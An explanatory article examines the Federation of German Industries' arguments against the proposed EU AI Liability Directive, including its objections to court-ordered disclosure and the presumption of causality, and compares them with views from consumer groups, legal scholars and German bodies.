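# The Federation of German Industries' opposition to the EU AI Liability Directive

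## The proposed directive and the federation that opposed it

The AI Liability Directive was a draft European Union law that would have made it easier to win compensation in court for harm involving an AI system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 28 September 2022. The Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, or BDI) asked legislators first to delay it and keep it narrow, and later to abandon it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

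An EU directive requires each member state to change its own law to reach the result the directive sets. This one needed the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where national governments sit, and got neither, so no court ever applied it. The dispute between the Commission and the BDI was therefore largely about predictions of how hard AI would make ordinary lawsuits and what the proposed remedy would do to companies.

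### What an injured person must prove

When someone suffers harm and has no contract with the party responsible, national law decides whether that party must pay. The usual rule is fault-based liability, under which the claimant has to prove the damage, a breach of a duty of care by the defendant, and a causal link between the two. A duty of care is a standard of conduct the law requires to protect other people's health, property or other interests. Some national laws also provide for strict liability in certain cases, where the defendant pays whether or not it did anything wrong.

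A passenger whose wrist is broken by a cleaning robot in a railway station can easily prove the injury, but proving a breach of duty is harder. The passenger might have to show that the developer trained the robot's vision system on poor data, or that the station operator sent it into a crowd against the instructions for use, and those companies hold the records that would settle either point. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) notes that EU safety law would require companies to document and log what their riskier AI systems do, but would give the injured person no right to see the records. It adds that so many people help design, build and run such a system that a victim may struggle even to identify whom to sue.

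Causation is harder still to prove when an AI system is involved, because the passenger must show both that the company's lapse influenced what the system did and that the system's action caused the injury. Ordinary evidence, such as testimony from witnesses who saw the robot hit the passenger, may well establish the second step. The first requires explaining why the robot moved as it did. If outsiders cannot inspect how its software works, and the robot chooses its own path, the passenger may be unable to connect the poor data or the ignored instructions to the collision. The European Commission thought that this could make the burden of proof "excessively difficult, if not impossible" to meet.

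The Commission's proposal did not cover damage that a person causes after taking advice from an AI system, for instance when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis and then chooses the treatment. The damage then follows from a human decision, which a court can examine as it would any other. The Commission also accepted that with some systems the claimant could get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link unaided. Its account of the problem was mostly a forecast. The proposal's explanatory memorandum draws on an expert group, three outside studies and a public consultation, but cites no lawsuit that failed because an AI system was too opaque.

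### The Commission's reasons

The memorandum opens with a 2020 Ipsos survey of European enterprises, in which liability ranked among the top three barriers to using AI. Among companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability, making it the most important external obstacle.

That figure is decent evidence that liability worried companies, but weaker evidence for this particular law. A company might name liability because it cannot predict what a court would do, which a common European rule could help with. It might just as easily name liability because it does not want to pay, in which case a rule that helps claimants makes matters worse. The Commission interpreted the figure the first way, but the BDI's later objections fit the second much better.

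The European Commission expected victims to face high up-front costs and longer proceedings than in cases without AI, which would deter some from claiming compensation. Its stated aim was to give people injured by AI systems the same protection as people injured by any other technology. It feared that without equal protection, people would trust AI less and companies would be slower to adopt it.

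The remaining reasons concerned the single market. Judges who sympathised with the victim of an opaque AI system might stretch existing rules case by case, leaving companies unable to predict or insure their liability. Governments might also legislate separately. The Commission noted that national AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal mentioned work on liability, and warned of 27 different regimes, which would particularly burden small firms without their own lawyers. Drawing on a Deloitte study, it estimated that harmonised rules would increase the production value of the affected cross-border trade by 5 to 7%, and it put the gain in the EU's AI market at between €500 million and €1.1 billion in 2025.

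These estimates deserve some caution because the proposal would have harmonised rather little. It set only minimum rules, so member states could keep or introduce rules more favourable to claimants, including strict liability. National law would still have defined fault, damage and the standard of proof. A company selling in ten countries would still have faced ten bodies of liability law, though all ten would have shared the minimum rules.

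The Commission proposed easing the burden of proof first and reconsidering strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after the deadline for national implementation. The European Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. In the Commission's consultation from October 2021 to January 2022, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions also favoured strict liability, together with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that replied thought strict liability disproportionate. They were more open to easing the burden of proof, especially small and medium-sized firms, but warned against shifting it entirely to the defendant. Business opinion in 2022 was therefore divided over the milder measures, and the BDI's later rejection of the whole proposal should not be taken as the view of European companies in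 general.

### Three laws with different jobs

The Commission designed the AI Liability Directive to work alongside two other laws, both of which have since been adopted.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, aims to prevent harm. It bans a small number of uses of AI and otherwise sets safety and documentation duties according to risk, with the heaviest falling on the categories it designates as "high-risk AI systems". The duties bind the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. (The 2022 proposal called the deployer a "user".) Public authorities check compliance and impose penalties, but the Act does not provide compensation for people who are injured anyway.

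The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, does provide for compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, though the claimant must show the defect, the damage and the link between them. EU law has had a directive of this kind since 1985, and the new version expressly covers software and AI. BDI described that change as a massive extension and tightening of liability in *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, its position paper of 4 December 2024. However, the directive is aimed at producers and covers only certain types of damage, which mainly individuals suffer.

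The AI Liability Directive would have applied to fault-based claims under national law. These claims can be brought against anyone whose fault caused the harm, including providers and deployers, and the claimant can be a business or a public body. They can also cover harms such as discrimination or a breach of privacy where national law allows compensation for them. The directive would have changed how claimants prove such claims without creating a new right to sue.

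If the station robot counted as high-risk, the AI Act would require its provider to design and test it carefully. If the robot was defective, the Product Liability Directive would let the passenger claim against the manufacturer. If the robot was not defective but the station operator ignored the instructions, the passenger would need a fault-based claim against the operator, which is the kind of claim the AI Liability Directive was meant to help with.

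Two provisions carried most of the proposal:

- Article 3 would have empowered courts to order providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to disclose relevant evidence about a system suspected of causing damage.
- Article 4 would have required courts, under certain conditions, to presume that the defendant's fault led to the AI system's output, unless the defendant disproved it.

The disclosure rule and the presumption both relied heavily on the AI Act. The records open to disclosure were largely those the Act requires companies to keep, and for high-risk AI systems, the fault that could trigger the presumption was a breach of certain duties in the Act. In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker called the liability proposals and the AI Act "inherently intertwined".

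Because the directive depended on the AI Act, legislators could hardly settle the liability rules while the Act was still changing. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a timeline of the file, they suspended their discussions until the Act was adopted. On 24 July 2024 the European Commission's staff sent national delegations *AI Liability Directive* (2024), a new version aligned with the final AI Act. It replaced "users" with "deployers" and references to draft laws with references to adopted ones. The opening justification was unchanged from 2022 and still included the survey from 2020.

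### The BDI and its members

The BDI, founded in 1949, is an association of associations. According to BDI's *Members*, only bodies that represent a whole industrial or service sector across Germany can join, though a single company can apply to a separate support association. A manufacturer therefore reaches the BDI through its sector body, and the BDI publishes common positions for industries whose interests may differ.

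In the German Lobby Register, the Bundestag's public database of lobbying, the BDI stated on 20 August 2026 that it represented 38 sector associations with more than 100,000 companies and about eight million employees in Germany (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The same entry lists 32 formal members as of 1 January 2026. Most of the difference is probably due to six associations that share a single membership. When the Commission was preparing its proposal, the BDI had slightly more associations. It counted 40 in *EU-Data-Act-Proposal*, a May 2022 statement on a different EU law.

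The figure of 100,000 companies measures the reach of the member associations, not how many companies had a view on the AI Liability Directive, and many of them may never have heard of it.

The BDI names cars, electrical engineering, mechanical engineering and chemicals as Germany's four largest industries. Companies in these sectors can be either providers or deployers under AI law. A machine builder that sells an AI-controlled press under its own name may be a provider, and the factory that runs the press is a deployer. Under the proposal, either could have faced a disclosure order or a presumption of causality. Either could also have brought a claim, since the Commission meant the rules to protect businesses as well as individuals. A factory damaged by a supplier's faulty system, for example, could have used them. The BDI's position papers treat companies only as defendants.

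The federation has its head office in Berlin and other offices in Brussels, Washington and Beijing. It has kept the Brussels liaison office since 1958, according to BDI's history of its foreign offices. It shares that office with the Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA), according to the contact details in BDI's *The Federation of German Industries Berlin Office*. The December 2024 paper lists one contact in the legal department, with a Brussels telephone number, and one in the digital department in Berlin.

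Both federations belong to BusinessEurope, a Brussels-based confederation of national business federations that lobbies the EU institutions. According to BDI's *BusinessEurope*, they were among the eight federations that founded the confederation in 1958 under an earlier name. The BDI could therefore lobby the EU institutions on the directive itself or through BusinessEurope, and it could press the German government, which had a vote in the Council. The BDI writes in its Lobby Register entry that it measures its success by how far its positions become political reality.

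Two papers contain most of the BDI's positions on the AI Liability Directive. *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a joint BDI and BDA paper, dates from July 2023, when the AI Act was still under negotiation. It is a six-page list of demands on that Act, with one short section on liability. The BDI's own five-page paper of December 2024 is entirely about the proposed directive.

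## Whether a separate AI liability law was needed

In its July 2023 paper, the BDI wanted legislators to wait and then write narrow rules, but by its second paper, in December 2024, it wanted them to stop work on the directive.

No BDI response to the Commission's 2021–22 consultation has been found, nor any BDI comment on the proposal from autumn 2022, though one may exist. Other German organisations reacted quickly. The digital industry association Bitkom, in its *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für eine Richtlinie* (2022), agreed with the Commission that liability questions had made companies hesitant about AI. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states in federal legislation, welcomed the proposal's aim in December 2022.

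### From delay to rejection

In the July 2023 paper, BDI and BDA said legally certain rules on damage caused by AI were very important. They asked legislators to finish the AI Act before negotiating on liability, so that the two laws would fit together. They said any new rules should let courts order disclosure of evidence only as a last resort, limit presumptions in the claimant's favour to very narrow circumstances, and protect trade secrets. They thought a full reversal of the burden of proof or compulsory insurance would go too far for the time being.

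The Commission had proposed neither measure. The two federations rejected what consumer groups wanted and bargained over what the Commission had proposed, but they did not argue that a directive was unnecessary.

On 4 December 2024 the BDI argued that there was now no legal gap for a separate AI liability law to fill. The AI Act had entered into force four months earlier, which met the BDI's main condition from July 2023. The BDI wanted governments and companies to apply the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive first, and the EU to consider targeted additions only if a fresh evaluation showed a need. By the BDI's timetable, the AI Act's duties would start in August 2026 or August 2027 depending on risk, and member states had until the end of 2026 to implement the Product Liability Directive. Allowing time to gain practical experience with both, the wait would have lasted until late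 in the decade.

The best, though incomplete, explanation for the shift is the adoption of the Product Liability Directive, which gave claimants its own disclosure rule and presumptions. The Commission had already proposed that directive in 2022, so BDI and BDA could have called the AI Liability Directive redundant in July 2023. Perhaps they were waiting for the final text, or had no room for the point in one short section of a paper about the AI Act. Either way, the condition for negotiating had changed from finishing one law to trying out two.

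### What the existing laws cover

The BDI expected the two new laws, together with national tort law, to make it much easier for claimants to get information about an AI system and enforce their claims. This is largely true for people injured by defective products. The German law implementing the Product Liability Directive lets courts order companies to disclose relevant information and eases the burden of proof (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Claimants can also sue importers and, under certain conditions, online platforms, which helps when the manufacturer is outside the EU.

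The AI Act contributes less. According to Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), it gives individuals only the rights to an explanation and to complain to a supervisory authority, so a claimant still needs another law to obtain a company's records.

The Product Liability Directive covers personal injury, property damage and loss of data. Frattone lists three kinds of harm that it leaves out:

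- Pure financial loss is money lost without any injury or damaged property. A sound business might lose a loan because a bank's scoring system misjudged it.
- Infringements of personality rights include violations of privacy and reputation. A face recognition system might identify the wrong person as a thief.
- Damage to commercially used property would include a factory press wrecked by faulty control software.

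Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when they put the product on the market.

National law fills these gaps in one sense, since fault-based claims are not limited to consumers or physical harm. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) gives lost profit as an example of what such claims can cover in some countries. If "no legal gap" means that the injured party usually has some legal basis for suing, the BDI's claim is defensible. But these claimants must prove fault and causation under the ordinary rules, without the help the Product Liability Directive gives. The Commission proposed a second directive because proving them is difficult.

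That second directive would also have left gaps. A claimant would still have received no compensation for a lost loan where national law provides none.

The exclusion of commercial property matters to the BDI's own members, who own factories. Many of their disputes would be with suppliers, and in those they could rely on their contracts. But if another tenant's cleaning robot wrecks a manufacturer's equipment in a shared warehouse, the manufacturer has no contract with that tenant to rely on and would have to prove fault, unless national law makes the tenant strictly liable. The BDI's paper does not cover this situation.

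### Courts and the missing lawsuits

The BDI argued that courts had applied existing liability rules to new technologies before and could do the same with AI. It pointed to German doctrines that already help claimants, including one that can require a defendant to set out facts the claimant cannot access.

Frattone's examples of how courts have treated opaque software are less reassuring. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected the formula behind a private company's credit scores as a trade secret. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that automated risk assessment in welfare fraud investigations violated the right to private life. Neither case was an ordinary claim for compensation, so they are weak evidence of how a court would handle an injury, but they suggest that a claimant's access to an algorithm could vary considerably between countries.

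There was almost no evidence from actual compensation claims. The European Commission admitted in its impact assessment that no court case had yet shown the problem it wanted to solve. It explained that most of the systems it was worried about, those whose behaviour is opaque, autonomous or hard to predict, were not yet on the market. It considered existing liability law adequate for conventional software that follows rules written by its programmers. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) reports that Czechia raised the absence of cases again when governments discussed the proposal in the Council.

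The best argument against the directive is probably that a legislator would normally want to know that some deserving claims had failed before changing the rules of evidence in 27 countries. The BDI's paper does not make this argument.

The absence of cases is still weak evidence that victims were coping. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) argued in its *Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022) that consumers often do not sue because the cost and risk are out of proportion to what they might win. If so, there could be very few judgments even if victims had serious difficulty proving their claims. The lack of lawsuits is also a problem for the BDI's position, because it means the courts have not shown that they can handle such cases.

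### Who should change the rules of evidence

The BDI held that changes to general civil law, including rules of evidence, should in principle be left to national legislators. This is a normative position that data cannot refute. Several governments had similar doubts. Nannini reports that Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable procedure for obtaining evidence before a lawsuit, and that France wrote in October 2024 that the proposal "does not seem justified". The BDI acknowledged that the EU had already adopted disclosure rules in a few other laws, most recently the Product Liability Directive, so the principle already had exceptions.

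Nannini argues that because the matter is left to national legislators, harms outside the Product Liability Directive now fall under the 27 different regimes the Commission warned of. The argument is sound, but it overstates what the proposal would have done. Verfassungsblog notes that companies would still have needed local lawyers even with the directive. Frattone concludes that abandoning the directive affects victims more than businesses.

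A 2024 study for the European Parliament's research service proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, which would have made the rules more uniform because it applies directly in every member state. The study also proposed covering all software instead of AI alone. The BDI rejected both ideas in a single sentence, along with new categories of AI not found in the AI Act and general strict liability for the AI sector.

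There is a reasonable case for covering all software. Frattone points out that simple programs outside the AI Act's definition can also cause serious harm and leave victims with similar problems of proof. In 2022, vzbv also noted that consumers often cannot tell whether the system that harmed them is AI. The Commission, however, holds that conventional software poses no special problem for existing law.

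A regulation would have reduced the differences between countries more than the directive, but it would also have interfered more with national court procedure. Governments that disliked the directive because of that interference would hardly have preferred a regulation. The BDI's objection on this point is stronger against more ambitious proposals.

### The case for a stronger law

vzbv started from the opposite end. It agreed with the Commission that existing rules were inadequate for harm caused by AI, but it thought the proposed directive would hardly help consumers. They would still have to prove that the defendant was at fault, which would usually mean paying an expert to interpret technical records.

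Its clearest example is an insurer that uses software to read emotions in customers' faces and detect fraud. If the software is less accurate for people with dark skin, a rejected customer may have suffered discrimination but lack the facts to make a discrimination claim plausible. A court would then refuse to order disclosure. vzbv therefore expected the AI Liability Directive to fail in practice for discrimination, one of the harms for which it should have offered more than the Product Liability Directive.

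vzbv therefore wanted strict liability backed by compulsory insurance, especially for high-risk AI. It compared self-learning systems to cars and animals, whose owners may have to pay for typical accidents even when they have been careful. It also wanted to abolish the defence for undiscoverable defects, because the provider of a system that keeps learning could always say that the fault developed after the sale.

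If vzbv was right about the hurdles, the BDI was wrong that no gap existed, but it also had less to fear from the proposal than it thought. Consumers are unlikely to bring many lawsuits through a procedure they can barely use. The risk to companies would have come mainly from better-funded claimants. vzbv expected other businesses to be able to use the rules, and it welcomed a provision that would have let consumer organisations bring collective actions.

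### The prediction of over-compliance

The BDI argued that an excessive liability regime would drive companies to "over-compliance" with the AI Act. The Act reserves its heavy duties for high-risk systems, but Article 4 of the proposed directive would have allowed a presumption of causality for other systems too. The BDI expected developers of these lower-risk systems to follow the high-risk rules on risk management as a precaution, which would raise costs and discourage new products.

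The BDI's paper gives no survey, cost estimate or company example to support its prediction. Frattone and vzbv, who take the other side, do not test the prediction with data either. Because the directive never became law, nobody can check how companies would have reacted to it.

The mechanism is plausible, at least for cautious firms. Frattone notes that judges can use the AI Act's duties as a benchmark when deciding what counts as reasonable care. The developer of a low-risk system might therefore want to show that it had followed the stricter standard even though it didn't have to. But judges can use that benchmark under ordinary national law, so some of this pressure exists without the directive. The Product Liability Directive adds more pressure, because a manufacturer that is liable for defects regardless of fault has good reason to prevent them.

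The proposal also limited the presumption's effect. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove causation, and the claimant would still have had to establish fault. Such a rule seems likely to have led to some extra caution. The BDI considered only the cost of that caution, but whether it would have been wasteful also depends on how much harm it would have prevented.

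### The German product liability law

The BDI relied heavily on the Product Liability Directive in its 2024 case against a separate AI liability law, but it later criticised the German bill implementing that directive. The Bundestag held the first reading on 4 March 2026 and sent the bill to its legal affairs committee, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026). On 31 March the BDI said that German industry took an extremely critical view of the stricter rules. It objected to the wider scope, the disclosure duties, the presumptions and the end of liability caps, and warned of a new commercial litigation culture. It also complained that a balanced system, proven over decades, was being tilted against one side, which was almost word for word what it had said about the AI Liability Directive.

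The BDI welcomed the government's decision not to go beyond the directive's requirements. It also asked for a higher threshold for claimants to obtain evidence, better protection of trade secrets, and explanatory notes urging courts to interpret the presumptions narrowly.

In 2024 the BDI argued against a separate AI liability law by telling legislators that the Product Liability Directive would soon make it much easier for claimants to get information and win their cases. In 2026 it asked for a narrow reading of the provisions that were supposed to make this easier. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a law can go too far and still make another law unnecessary, and the BDI had already described the Product Liability Directive as a massive tightening in December 2024. But the more narrowly courts read those provisions, the weaker the BDI's 2024 argument becomes.

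The BDI also took different positions on national rules in its two statements. In 2024 it wanted national legislators to keep control of the rules of evidence. In 2026 it called a uniform legal framework decisive for manufacturers that operate internationally and warned against national rules diverging. Both positions would have spared companies additional liability.

The Bundestag passed the bill on 8 October 2026, and the government published it in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The law applies from 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must implement the directive. Austria had not sent its bill to parliament five days before that deadline. The German law covers only products placed on the market from 9 December onwards, so it will probably be years before enough judgments show whether claimants' task is as easy as the BDI predicted.

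## Court-ordered disclosure and the presumption of causality

In December 2024, the BDI listed the changes it wanted to Articles 3 and 4 in case the negotiations continued despite its opposition. Only three of its points had appeared, in general terms, in the joint paper of July 2023: disclosure as a last resort, protection for trade secrets and narrow presumptions.

To see what those demands would have meant, suppose the directive had become law in its July 2024 version. A woman applies for a job at a logistics company that uses an outside developer's software to score applications. The software automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, and it rejects her within minutes. She meets every requirement in the advertisement, and she later hears that the company has interviewed two men with less experience. She once took three years off to look after her children, and she suspects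 that the software marks applicants down for such gaps, which would put women at a disadvantage.

Recruitment software of this kind counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so both articles apply. Neither would apply if a recruiter had rejected her after looking at the score, because a human would have made the decision. In this example, national law also gives her a fault-based claim for compensation.

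### Asking for the evidence

Under Article 3, the applicant must first ask the employer or the developer for the relevant evidence and be refused. Refusing has no consequences for the company at this stage, and vzbv expected the step to be a formality that only prolongs the procedure. The applicant must also know that a high-risk AI system was involved. vzbv doubted that job applicants would know this when the software runs in the background, because the developer may put the required conformity mark in the accompanying documents, which applicants are unlikely to see.

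The BDI wanted to delete Article 3. It called a right to disclosure alien to the continental European legal tradition, where each party presents the facts that support its own case. If the article stayed, the BDI wanted a narrow definition of who could request disclosure before suing. It described this pre-suit right as a completely new legal construct, absent even from the Product Liability Directive, and suggested first checking whether the AI Act's documentation duties would be enough to identify the right defendant.

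They probably wouldn't be for the applicant, because she has no right to read the documents. Without them, she cannot tell whether the fault lies in the developer's data or in how the employer set up the software.

The BDI is only partly right that court-ordered disclosure is new. According to *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023), a report by the „Digitaler Neustart“ working group of the German states' justice ministries, a 2008 law gave patent and copyright holders a right to evidence held by their opponents. People claiming damages under competition law have had a similar right since 2017. Both rules implement EU directives, and one purpose of the patent rule is to help the injured party prepare a lawsuit.

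The legislature put these claims in specialised statutes and did not change the code of civil procedure. The Bundesrat (2022) was therefore correct that German procedure had no instrument like Article 3. It still supported the article because it expected disclosure to put the two sides on a more equal footing in court.

The Arbeitsgruppe "Digitaler Neustart" also saw a practical reason to let people ask for evidence before they sue. If they had to sue first, some would go to court sooner than necessary and others would give up because of the cost. For example, the records might show that the software rejected an applicant because she had left a required field blank, which would spare both sides a lawsuit.

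### A plausible claim or a probable one

After the refusal, the applicant can ask a court to order disclosure. She must present facts and evidence that make her claim plausible, but the directive does not specify how plausible it must be or whether the test applies to every element of the claim. She has the advertisement, her CV, the speed of the rejection and what she has heard about the two men. Judges might disagree about whether that is enough.

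The BDI wanted anyone seeking disclosure before suing to show that their claim would probably succeed. It also wanted people who had already sued to pass an explicit test, which the draft directive did not require of them. This second demand would have changed little in Germany because, as the working group noted, courts there already examine whether the alleged facts would justify the claim. The group still thought clearer wording would help.

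The first demand has a precedent in German law, which requires patent and copyright holders to show a sufficient probability of infringement. One legal commentary puts that threshold at 80% or more, but the BDI gave no figure for its own demand. A patent holder can often buy the rival's product and take it apart. The applicant, who has only a rejection email, would have to show that discrimination was probable before seeing the records that could reveal it.

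vzbv expected many discrimination claims to fail even the plausibility test, and a higher threshold would probably stop most of them here, though someone whom a robot injured in front of witnesses might still pass.

### What the court can order

If the court finds her claim plausible, it can order the company to disclose what is necessary and proportionate to support it. The court must consider the legitimate interests of everyone concerned, including trade secrets, and the company must be able to challenge the order. As an example, the European Commission suggested disclosing only the parts of a data set that a claimant needs to prove a breach of the AI Act. Judges can also restrict who reads the documents or attends the hearing.

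The BDI objected that the draft did not define "relevant evidence", and feared that requests could turn into disproportionate inquiries. It proposed limiting the term to the documents, information and logs that the AI Act or certain EU product laws require, and asked that requests be specific and deadlines reasonable. These are sensible demands. The working group already read the draft as covering only records that companies had to keep, so the BDI's definition would mostly have made that reading explicit.

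The BDI found the draft's reference to the EU's trade secrets directive too abstract and wanted a list of protected AI information. In particular, it did not want defendants to have to disclose their algorithms or complete training data. The draft already limited disclosure to necessary evidence, so a court would be unlikely to order the disclosure of complete training data. But a blanket exemption for algorithms could defeat a job applicant's claim, because she may need to know how much weight the hiring software gives to career breaks.

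A court could instead let lawyers and experts examine the material under a duty of secrecy. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, the law professor Gerhard Wagner (2022) considered this a valid option, although the applicant herself would not see the evidence. Others shared the BDI's wish for more protection. The working group thought that existing German rules on secrecy in court would fall short of what Article 3 required, and the Bundesrat wanted the directive itself to keep disclosed secrets from the general public.

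More broadly, the BDI feared "fishing expeditions", requests made to find out whether a claim exists at all. This fear had some basis, because the Commission wanted people to be able to check whether their claim was well founded before suing. But a job applicant, for example, cannot ask for everything a company knows about its hiring. She must name a specific high-risk system and make her claim plausible, and even then she gets only the evidence she needs.

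Wagner thought that the plausibility test alone would reduce the risk of abuse to an acceptable level, and that fears of American-style pre-trial discovery were unfounded. He added that the loser usually pays the costs in European courts, which discourages people from using lawsuits as blackmail. That rule would probably deter the applicant more than a rival company with its own lawyers. The safeguards address most of the BDI's concern, but much would still depend on how generously national courts interpreted "plausible".

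### If the company disobeys

A court may order the developer to hand over its records on training data before the applicant has sued. If the developer does not comply, the directive creates no presumption against it. The applicant has to sue the developer and obtain another order in that lawsuit. If the developer disobeys that order too, Article 3(5) requires the court to presume the breach that the evidence was meant to prove, in this case a breach of the duty to use suitable training data. The developer can rebut this presumption.

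The BDI called this rule completely inappropriate and wanted courts to impose an ordinary sanction instead, such as a fine. It argued that disobeying an order should never affect the substance of a case by creating a fiction of fault. It also pointed out that the draft did not say how long a defendant had to produce the evidence before the presumption applied.

The missing deadline was a flaw, but the rest of the objection is weaker. A fine would punish the developer but leave the applicant without the evidence, and a large company might prefer to pay it. The working group thought the presumption would keep a compensation dispute from turning into a long dispute about documents. A company that valued its secret more than winning the case could withhold it and accept that it would probably lose.

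The developer can disprove the presumed breach, perhaps with the records it is withholding, so the presumption does not create a fiction. Wagner compared the rule to one in the draft Product Liability Directive, under which a court would presume a defect if the manufacturer withheld evidence.

### From the breach to the rejection

Article 4 would have helped the applicant with the link between the company's breach and what the software did. She would still have had to prove most of her case herself:

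| Element | In a claim against the developer | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of duty | The developer trained the software on unsuitable data | The applicant, unless the developer disobeyed a disclosure order in the lawsuit |
| Likely influence | The data could well have lowered her score | The applicant, but only as reasonably likely |
| Link from breach to output | The data did cause the rejection | The court presumes it, and the developer can rebut it |
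| Link from output to damage | The rejection caused her loss | The applicant |
| Damage | She lost income or suffered other harm that national law recognises | The applicant |

Only certain breaches can trigger the presumption. For the developer of a high-risk system, these are breaches of duties concerning training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or the correction of known problems. An employer can trigger the presumption by ignoring the instructions, failing to monitor the system or feeding it irrelevant data. In July 2024, the European Commission added the use of insufficiently representative data. The breached duty must also be directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, so a failure to file documents with an authority would not be enough.

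The presumption would not establish that the applicant would have got the job. If 200 people applied, she may find it hard to prove that the rejection cost her any wages, though she would not need to if national law compensates for the discrimination itself.

She could also lose the presumption if the developer showed that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The working group found this ambiguous, because a company that obeyed a disclosure order might argue that its documents had given her enough. She would probably still need an expert to interpret them.

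The BDI wanted to restrict the presumption to high-risk systems, partly because it expected developers of other systems to over-comply. This would not affect the applicant. But the Bundesrat noticed that the draft could, in some cases, treat developers of high-risk systems more leniently than others. Only the listed breaches count against them, while a breach of any relevant duty of care can count against developers of other systems. The BDI's change would have removed this inconsistency by denying the presumption to everyone harmed by those other systems.

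The BDI welcomed the requirement that the breached duty be meant to prevent the damage, and wanted to limit it further to duties in the AI Act. The draft already set this limit for the developer of the recruitment software. For the employer, Wagner read the list of breaches as open, so breaches of other duties under national law could also count. The BDI's change would have excluded those duties, possibly including an employer's duties under equal treatment law.

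The BDI's request for clearer terms had the best support. One phrase it said urgently needed clarification was "excessively difficult", the condition for applying the presumption to systems that are not high-risk. The Bundesrat had made the same complaint two years earlier and explained it better. It argued that there is no normal level of difficulty in proving something, so a court has nothing to measure an excess against. It suggested comparing the difficulty with those that already lead national law to ease the burden of proof.

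The working group expected the phrase to exclude few claimants, since almost anyone facing opaque software could meet the condition. If so, the presumption would often have applied to ordinary AI systems, and the BDI had reason to worry about its reach.

### Whether the presumption reverses the burden of proof

The BDI accepted that the presumption was not formally a complete reversal of the burden of proof, but argued that on this point the effect would be the same because the company would have to prove a negative.

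The argument has some force for the single link from breach to output. German procedural law normally requires full proof of the opposite to rebut a legal presumption, and casting doubt on it is not enough. The working group cited the legal scholar Eichelberger, who thought such proof would usually be as impossible for the company as proof of causation is for the victim. The group concluded that substantial doubt should be enough. However, the directive left the standard of proof to national law, so a German court might have required more than that.

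The presumption still differs from a reversal of the burden of proof because the applicant must first establish a relevant breach, and it must be reasonably likely that the breach influenced her score. Under a reversal, the developer would have to disprove the causal link from the outset.

The developer may also find it easier to prove its case than the BDI suggested. It could run her application through a version of the software trained on suitable data and show that this version still rejects her. That would be harder if the developer had not kept the original system, and harder still if the system were a robot that chose its path once in a moving crowd, so the BDI's objection is stronger in those cases.

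The rules come closest to reversing the burden of proof when a developer disobeys a disclosure order. The court then presumes that the developer breached its duty of care, which can trigger the presumption of causality. Wagner called this a "cascade" of presumptions. The developer can avoid it by handing over the records.

The Bundesrat welcomed the graduated rules on the burden of proof and found that they would fit into German liability law. It also praised the Commission for limiting its interference with national civil law, whereas the BDI thought the proposal would interfere deeply with it. The Bundesrat's opinion is good evidence that the presumption was less alien to German law than the BDI suggested.

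### What German law already offered

The BDI named two German doctrines that, in its view, already produce fair results without extensive disclosure. One is the secondary burden of presenting facts, which applies when the claimant cannot know what happened and the defendant can reasonably be expected to explain it. The defendant must then answer the allegation in detail, and the court treats the allegation as undisputed if the defendant only denies it.

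This could help the applicant, because a court might require the employer to explain how the software scored her. It also weakens the BDI's objection to Article 3(5), because a defendant that withholds information can lose on the disputed issue under this doctrine too.

But the doctrine helps her only after she has sued. It requires the employer to state facts but not to hand over its records. If the employer gives a detailed explanation, she still has to disprove it. A separate rule lets German courts order a party to produce documents, but the working group noted that it covers only documents that someone has specifically identified. Article 3 was also meant to cover documents the injured person does not know about.

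The other doctrine is producer liability, which German courts developed for harm from defective products. Once the injured person has shown that a defect caused the harm, the manufacturer generally has to prove that it was not at fault. This rule is more favourable to claimants than the AI Liability Directive, which normally left them to prove fault. But under producer liability the claimant must still prove the defect and the causal link, and Wagner pointed out that product liability under national tort law includes no duty to disclose evidence.

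Producer liability would not help the applicant against her employer, which did not make the software. Her claim against the developer would be uncertain because, as Wagner noted, no court had yet decided whether the manufacturer of speech recognition software is liable for discriminatory language. The two doctrines come closer to replacing the directive for a passenger injured by a defective robot than for a rejected job applicant.

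### Critics who found the rules too weak

vzbv, which wanted strict liability for consumers, complained that the Commission had created a highly complex law for experts. It would have kept Article 4 only for companies. Hacker called the Commission's approach half-hearted and its presumptions narrowly defined. He wanted strict liability for some high-risk systems, such as autonomous vehicles. For systems that rank and reject people, however, he thought rebuttable presumptions might be enough, because such systems inevitably disadvantage someone even when they work properly. His presumptions would have covered defects as well as causality.

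Wagner doubted that the directive was needed. He thought its complicated rules would help injured people very little, and that it would play no role in claims against manufacturers for personal injury, which the Product Liability Directive covered. This is close to the BDI's view, but Wagner thought the AI Liability Directive could do some good in cases of discrimination.

The working group of the justice ministries preferred the AI Liability Directive's graduated approach to the draft Product Liability Directive, which extended disclosure and an eased burden of proof to all products, including simple ones. The group feared that the draft would overregulate manufacturers and hold back innovation. The EU adopted the Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the BDI then cited it as a reason to drop the AI Liability Directive.

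## Allies, lobbying and the Commission's withdrawal

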